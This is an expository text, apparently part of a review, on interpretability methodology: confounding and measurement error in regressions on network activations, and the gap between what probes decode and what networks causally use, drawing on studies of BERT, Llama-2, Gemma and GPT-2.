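A control can increase the bias. Suppose that an unmeasured property u adds 0.5u to a unit's activation and has a correlation of 0.2 with grammar, and that all variables have variance 1. A regression on grammar alone gives it a false weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Suppose we then add a control that explains 80% of the variance of grammar but is unrelated to u and has no effect on the unit. The residual of grammar has a variance of 0.2 and the same covariance with the activation, so the false weight rises to 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) analyses this amplification and notes that its size depends only on how the controls predict the feature in a linear regression, whether or not the true relationship is linear.

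### Correcting for measurement error

Errors-in-variables models build the reliability of a feature into the regression. Random error increases the variance of the control but leaves its covariances with other variables unchanged, so the correction is to replace the measured variance with the part that is not error. In the example with word identity, the measured variance is 1 and the corrected variance is ρ. The weight of grammar becomes

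(0.56ρ − 0.392) / (ρ − 0.448)

where 0.392 is the product of the control's correlations with the activation and with grammar, and 0.448 is the square of its correlation with grammar. With ρ = 1, which is what ordinary regression assumes, the weight is 0.30. With the correct value of 0.7, it is exactly 0.

The corrected weight depends heavily on the assumed reliability. A reliability of 0.8 gives grammar a weight of 0.16, and 0.6 gives −0.37. Values of 0.448 or less are impossible, because they would require a correlation of 1 or more between grammar and true word identity. When the reliability is unknown, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis over a range of assumed values to see where the conclusion changes.

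Comparing several measures of the same property lets us estimate their reliability. If three measures have independent errors, the reliability of the first is r₁₂r₁₃/r₂₃, where each r is the correlation between two of them. Structural equation models extend this by estimating the measurement errors together with the relationships between the true values. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* also starts from at least three imperfect labels, and *Many Proxy Controls* (2021) treats a large set of covariates as noisy measures of a confounder. For word identity, the obvious measures would be embeddings from different sources. But embeddings trained on similar text probably miss the same information, which would make them look more reliable than they are.

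Westfall and Yarkoni tested structural equation models on data from 604 people who had filled in two personality questionnaires, both of which measure extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. In ordinary regressions, the two measures of one of these traits often both seemed to contribute separately to predicting people's behaviour. This almost never happened once the models accounted for measurement error.

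The correction makes estimates less precise, so it requires more data. With strong confounding, detecting a true partial correlation of 0.2 with 80% probability took about 200 people when the control was measured without error, 400 when its reliability was 0.8, and 2,300 when it was 0.4. For artificial networks, the extra samples are usually easy to collect.

Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, compared two corrections that need only an assumed error variance. Regression calibration rescales the weight of the mismeasured feature by a formula equivalent to the one above. Simulation-extrapolation adds increasing amounts of artificial noise to the feature, records how the weight changes, and extends the curve backwards to estimate the weight without error. In their simulations, where the error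 was in the feature of interest, the median bias was 0.8% for regression calibration and −19.0% for simulation-extrapolation. Simulation-extrapolation would also do worse in the word identity example, where adding the usual amounts of noise to the control and fitting a quadratic curve leaves grammar with a weight of 0.17 instead of 0.

### Properties that nobody labelled

Leaving a property out of the model causes omitted-variable bias, which also distorts directions computed from differences in means. Even a long list of controls may not prevent it. In *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research*, Press (2025) set out to "prove" the implausible hypothesis that drinking alcohol directly leads people to misuse inhalants such as glue and spray paint. In a US survey of 56,705 people, alcohol use predicted the use of all 11 inhalants after controlling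 for health and demographics. When Press added marijuana, seven hallucinogens and cigarettes as controls, three of the associations remained significant.

Press also simulated surveys in which one hidden trait influences every answer and no answer influences another. In a logistic regression with k predictors, each predictor had a false coefficient of about 3r/k, where r is the correlation between any two answers. Going from one control (k = 2) to nine (k = 10) therefore reduces the false coefficient only to a fifth of its size.

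*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes an unlabelled confound in brain scans of people listening to stories. Part of the measured response follows the timing of the scan instead of the content of the story, and features that encode only position can predict it. The study uses an AI agent to build encoding models and rewards any improvement in prediction, so these features can raise a model's score without any connection to language.

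Sensitivity analysis asks how strong an omitted property would have to be to change the conclusion. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, in *sensemakr*, a tutorial for a software package, describe a robustness value that answers this with one number. Let P be the share of the variance left over by the controls that the feature explains, and f² = P / (1 − P). The robustness value for reducing the feature's weight to zero is

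RV = ½ [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²]

In the word identity example, grammar explains 0.051 of the 0.657 variance that the control leaves unexplained, so P is 0.078 and RV is 0.25. An omitted property could account for the whole result if it explained 25% of the remaining variance of both grammar and the activation, or more of one and less of the other. The part of word identity that our measure missed explains 35% of what remains of grammar and 16% of what remains of the activation, which is exactly enough to account for the result.

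Researchers still have to judge whether an omitted property of that strength is plausible. Cinelli and colleagues suggest comparing the omitted property with a known control, for example by calculating the bias if it were as strong as word length. Their method also covers several omitted properties at once, including nonlinear ones, as long as the assumed strength is that of all of them together. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) extends such bounds to flexible machine-learning models.

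### Nonlinear effects and interactions

A perfectly measured control can still fail if its effect is nonlinear. Suppose we sort words into three equally large groups by frequency, coded 1 for rare, 2 for medium and 3 for common, and a unit's activation is 1 for common words and 0 for all others. Of the common words, 80% are function words such as "the" and "of", and none of the others are. A linear frequency column gives an R² of 0.75. Adding a column for function words raises it to 0.85, so function words seem to contribute 0.10, although the unit responds only to frequency.

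When the regression has one column for each frequency group, R² is 1 and the contribution of function words disappears. For controls with many values, *Interpretation of Linear Regression Coefficients under Mean Model Miss-Specification* (2014) describes a regression that is linear in the feature of interest but includes the squares and products of the controls.

The products capture interactions. For example, a unit might respond to the sound "t" only after "s". If the current sound was "t" half the time and, independently, the previous sound was "s" half the time, separate columns for the two sounds would explain two thirds of the unit's variance. A feature for words that contain "st" could explain some of the remaining third.

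*Do speech foundation models really learn words?* addressed this possibility by using pairs and triples of neighbouring phonemes as controls. Removing single phonemes hardly changed how well linear probes could identify words across the layers. Removing triples reduced their accuracy substantially in most layers, which means that much of the apparent word information in those layers was information about short sequences of sounds. In the layers where words were easiest to identify (7 and 8 in wav2vec 2.0, 9 and 10 in HuBERT), accuracy stayed well above the 50.3% achievable from the triple alone. The study did not test longer sequences, which are too rare for a reliable fit, so they could still account for some of the remaining accuracy.

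Another option is to use a nonlinear encoding model. *Mind the Gap* (2025) fits nonlinear models that predict brain activity from sound features, from meaning features and from both, then partitions the variance in the usual way. These models can capture curved effects and interactions without specifying them in advance, but they cannot recover information missing from the control features. Biostatisticians have several methods for handling measurement error and nonlinear effects together, and *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling* sets out a blinded simulation study to compare them.

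## Whether the network uses what a probe finds

Even when every control is measured perfectly, a feature can explain a large unique share of a layer's variance without affecting what the network does, because later layers may not use it. Measuring how much the variance a feature explains differs from the network's use of it in practice requires a network whose task is completely known.

### An easy feature and a hard one

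Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, built such networks. The input was a list of 32 binary numbers, and a small four-layer network had to compute two features of it, each at a separate output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The other 27 inputs were irrelevant. The two features were statistically independent, so there was no shared variance to divide between them.

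After training, the network's outputs were perfectly accurate for both features on new inputs. Lampinen and colleagues then fitted an encoding model for each feature to the last layer before the outputs, and computed R² on held-out inputs. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%.

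Someone who didn't know the task could easily miss the hard feature. In a plot of the layer's first two principal components, the inputs form two clusters that match the easy feature. If only those two components are kept, the network's accuracy is still perfect on the easy feature but falls to chance on the hard one, and it stays at chance until at least four components are kept.

Lampinen and colleagues also checked that the activation patterns they found control the outputs. They subtracted the encoding model's prediction for inputs without a feature from its prediction for inputs with it, and added multiples of this difference to the activations. These edits could flip the network's answer about either feature for every input, and only extremely large edits changed its answer about the other feature. Smaller edits were enough to flip the answer about the hard feature, so its small share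 of the variance did not mean that it had little influence on the output.

### Learning order and the ways to represent a nonlinear feature

The network learned the easy feature almost immediately and the hard one much later. The variance explained by the easy feature kept growing while the network learned the hard one, long after its answers about the easy feature had become perfect. To test whether this order mattered, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature first and added the easy one later. This narrowed the gap in variance explained, but the easy feature still explained more.

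Another reason for the gap is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. A simple case is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A layer could have one unit for OR and one for AND, whose difference is XOR:

| x | y | OR | AND | OR − AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The next layer can read XOR perfectly from these two units. But if the four input combinations are equally common, an XOR column in an encoding model explains only a third of each unit's variance, and the other two thirds is also part of how the network computes XOR. The same is true if the units instead respond to "x but not y" and "y but not x".

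Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a second encoding model with one column for every combination of the inputs that determine the hard feature (16 columns for four inputs). Any function of those inputs is a weighted sum of these columns, so the model also captures intermediate results such as OR and AND. When networks had learned both features together, a large gap remained even with these columns. When they had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature scored slightly higher.

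Learning order and the variety of possible representations together seem to explain most of the gap. The 16 columns give only an upper limit on the hard feature's share of the variance, because they also capture variance that contributes nothing to it, such as a leftover trace of a single input. The method also requires knowing which inputs matter, which researchers usually don't know for a real network.

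Features present in 10% of the training inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers that output several features in sequence, the earlier ones generally explained more. Easier features did not always explain more than harder ones. In some image networks (ResNets), shape explained more variance than colour, although the networks learned colour faster. In the small networks trained with a common method (the Adam optimiser with moderate dropout), the hard feature explained slightly more than the easy one by the end of training. There is therefore no standard correction that would turn a feature's R² into a measure of its importance.

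### Computing with encrypted numbers

The follow-up uses homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on encrypted data without decrypting it, to show how far representation and computation can diverge. A toy version of RSA, a standard encryption method, illustrates the idea for multiplication. It encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. Multiplying these encrypted numbers gives 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. Encrypting 8, the product of 2 and 4, also gives 17. Fully homomorphic schemes can handle any calculation built from additions and multiplications.

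A system that used homomorphic encryption would compute correctly with quantities that no linear probe could find in its activations. Lampinen and colleagues offer this only as an extreme case. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and they suggest that such constraints may push both brains and artificial networks towards simpler formats.

Lampinen and colleagues also think that analysing representations is still useful. The easy feature was the most visible one in their networks, and it did control an output. Networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, which correctly reflects that both compute the easy feature. But such an analysis can't show that the visible features are the only ones. They worry that researchers will concentrate on features with strong signals and overlook others that matter just as much. Ignoring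 variance altogether would not help, because a network with two outputs has at most two directions in its last layer that affect them, and most of the other directions would be noise.

### Decodable properties that a task does not need

A decoding probe can find features with little variance, but it also finds features that the network does not need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with networks that classified pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the answers. For comparison, they trained others on the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

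Probes then predicted the tense of new sentences from the activations. For one type of network, the probes were 82.8% accurate after the past-tense training and 82.9% accurate after the ordinary training, where chance is 50%. Similar experiments held the number (singular or plural) of the subject or the object constant. Across four types of network and three properties, probe accuracy never differed by more than 3 percentage points between the two kinds of training. The probes could not have reached this accuracy by memorising words, because their training data did not include the words that carried the property in the test sentences.

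Much of the information came from word embeddings trained in advance on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings, probe accuracy on tense fell from 75–84% to 60–63%, still above chance. They also used an artificial task in which networks classified whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

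These experiments show that a probe can find a property the task doesn't require, but the network's output may still depend on that property. Testing whether it does requires changing the activations.

### Removing a property and measuring the damage

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed linguistic properties from the last layer of BERT by repeated projection (INLP) and measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives their results for words left unmasked in the input, which BERT predicted with 94% accuracy before any removal.

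| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
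| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could identify the start and end of phrases quite accurately, but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was not significantly correlated with the damage from removal, though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation. Elazar and colleagues also caution against ranking the properties by damage, because the number of directions removed differed so much between properties.

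When the word to be predicted was hidden, removing part-of-speech information from BERT mostly affected function words. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% for conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. In one example, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate", an error one would expect if BERT no longer had information about which part of speech belonged there.

Removing 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions would hurt performance on almost any task. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment, removing random directions this time did more damage than INLP for grammatical relations and the 45 tags. LEACE, which needs to remove far fewer directions, did more damage than the random control, as expected. Removing the 45 tags with LEACE lowered word accuracy to 71.0%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94.0%. BERT's predictions therefore seem to depend on the removed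 information, but the drop is 23 points instead of the original 82.

Even this comparison is not entirely fair, because the two sets of directions match only in number. Directions that separate the tags' average activations probably carry more variance than random ones, so removing them changes the activations more.

### Probe directions that do not change the output

Activation patching copies activations from one input to another instead of removing information. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, removal tests whether information is relevant to the network's behaviour, while patching tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

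In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) used a form of patching to test regression probes for people's year of birth in Llama-2-7B. They replaced the component of one person's activations along the probe's direction with another person's, left the rest unchanged, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's. The mean squared error was 13.7 with a least-squares probe, the same as with no replacement, and 7.1 with a ridge probe. The best direction they found by directly optimising the effect on the output gave 6.4.

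The least-squares probe fitted its training data much better than the ridge probe did, but it did worse on held-out people, so a held-out test would have revealed the overfitting. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, however, the least-squares probe was about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe even on held-out data, and it still had almost no effect on the output.

The explanation lies in how regression weights each principal component of the activations. If a component has variance σ² and covariance c with the feature, and there are n data points, its weight is

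w = c / (σ² + λ/n)

Suppose one component of the activations has variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with a standardized feature, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.0005 with it. The first explains 25% of the feature's variance and the second only 0.25%. Least squares (λ = 0) nevertheless gives them weights of 0.5 and 5, so the probe points almost entirely along the second component, where the activations hardly vary. Ridge regression with λ/n = 0.1 gives them weights of 0.45 and 0.005.

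As λ grows, the probe's weights become proportional to the covariances, so its direction approaches that of the weights in an encoding model with that single feature. In Llama-2-7B, an intermediate penalty worked best. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty by its effect on the output, so their result does not show that the usual choice, based on prediction error, would find a direction the network uses. Even the best directions gave only partial control, roughly halving the error.

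A direction that affects the output can still be hard to interpret. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined the truth direction t_G from Bürger and colleagues in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They had told the model to answer questions about factual statements falsely. Removing the whole direction changed the model's answer for 18% of statements. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 16,384 features and removed 16 at a time. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with t_G changed only 6–7% of answers, and removing 16 random features changed about 1%.

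Alignment is a poor guide because a feature can point in exactly the right direction but have no influence if it is almost never active. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's output, removing them changed 17.6% of answers. The experiment covered one layer of one model. In a detailed breakdown for another set of 16 features, nearly all the changes were from "true" to "false", so removing such features biased the answers toward "false" and did not make the model more honest.

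### Fifteen features for names

*From Correlation to Cause* also tested whether GPT-2 small needs the fifteen name-selective features that explained 30.7% of its activations' variance. The test used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Removing all fifteen left the model correct on 98.4% of sentences. Its average preference for the right name, measured as a difference in logits (the scores before conversion to probabilities), fell only from 3.71 to 3.33.

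The study concludes that the features contribute to the answer but aren't necessary for it, because the network has other ways to reach the same result. However, each feature responds mainly to one name, so most of the fifteen are nearly inactive in any given sentence, and removing them all is a much smaller change than it sounds. The effect of a single feature on sentences containing the name it responds to is more informative, and it averaged about 0.7, roughly a fifth of the model's preference.

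Among ten features, the more selective ones tended to have less effect when removed (correlation −0.56), although with so few features this could be chance (p ≈ 0.09). Rewording the sentences left the features almost as active, but reduced the average effect of removing one from 0.89 to 0.42. A feature can therefore still detect a name reliably but have much less influence on the answer.

### Influence without decodability

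A network can also use information that a probe cannot accurately decode. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts squares and rectangles. The network divides an image into patches, keeps a list of activations for each patch, and reads its answer from an additional summary position. Huang and Chang copied a square's activations from an image with two objects into an image containing only that square. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from one to two, although probes could not accurately identify the count from such patches. In the final layers, probes on object patches were over 90% accurate, but copying the activations no longer had any effect.

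Huang and Chang suggest that by then the summary position has already collected the information it needs, so the information in the patches no longer affects the answer. Their patching replaced everything in a patch's activations, so the effect in the middle layers shows that something there influences the count, but it may not be a representation of the count itself. In images with more objects, patching often moved the answer towards the right number without reaching it.

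In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), the direction with the strongest effect on Qwen3-VL-8B's output distinguished two tasks with only 54.0% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. The direction may control something other than which task the model is doing, in which case its low accuracy is not surprising.

Decoding can also miss a cause, much as the joint model in the speech example could attribute the influence of sex to pitch. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) gives an example in which a signal affects a response only through a second signal, so it adds nothing to a decoder that already has the second one. The paper also shows that a signal can help a decoder without causing the response, when a hidden common cause drives both.

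### When the intervention inherits the confound

An intervention rules out a hidden common cause because the researcher sets the activations directly, so any change in the output must result from that. But the researcher still relies on labelled data to name the direction. If the direction mixes two correlated features, the intervention changes both, and the researcher may attribute the effect to the wrong one.

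The earlier example with two binary features shows how this happens. The activations were f₁v₁ + f₂v₂, with a correlation of 0.8 between the features and v₂ = (0, 2). Suppose the network's output is simply the second unit, 2f₂, so the network makes no use of f₁. Removing f₁ with LEACE changes the output to

2(f₂ − 0.8f₁)

This shrinks the output to a fifth of its size for most inputs, so the researcher would conclude that the network relies on f₁.

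Both controls that Elazar and colleagues used in amnesic probing would support the wrong conclusion here. The first removes a random direction. In a layer with hundreds of units, this would hardly affect the output, so removing f₁ would seem to do specific damage. The second supplies the correct labels of the removed property and retrains the final step to see whether performance recovers. It would recover completely, because adding 1.6f₁ to the damaged output gives 2f₂ again.

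The remedy is to find the direction using data in which the two features are uncorrelated. LEACE would then subtract only f₁v₁, and the output would stay the same. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, apply this principle to the probes that check an intervention. Their task is to choose the verb in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". In ordinary text, a probe for the number of the subject might partly rely on the number of the nearer noun. They therefore trained separate probes on sentences selected so that the numbers of the two nouns were independent. They used these probes to measure how thoroughly an intervention changed the subject's number (completeness) and how little it changed the other noun's (selectivity).

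Canby and colleagues found a trade-off between completeness and selectivity in BERT, and no method did well on both in every layer. Methods that switched singular and plural were far more reliable than methods that removed the information about number. Interventions with better combined scores on the two measures also had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb, so a poor intervention may have a weak effect even when the network uses the feature.

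An intervention also tests only the directions someone has chosen. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose them with regression, principal components or clustering, all of which favour features with high variance. A strong intervention on one such feature can also overwhelm the contributions of others, making that feature look like the only mechanism behind the behaviour. They recommend looking for missed features by characterising the network's behaviour as completely as possible and identifying parts of it that the known features do not control.
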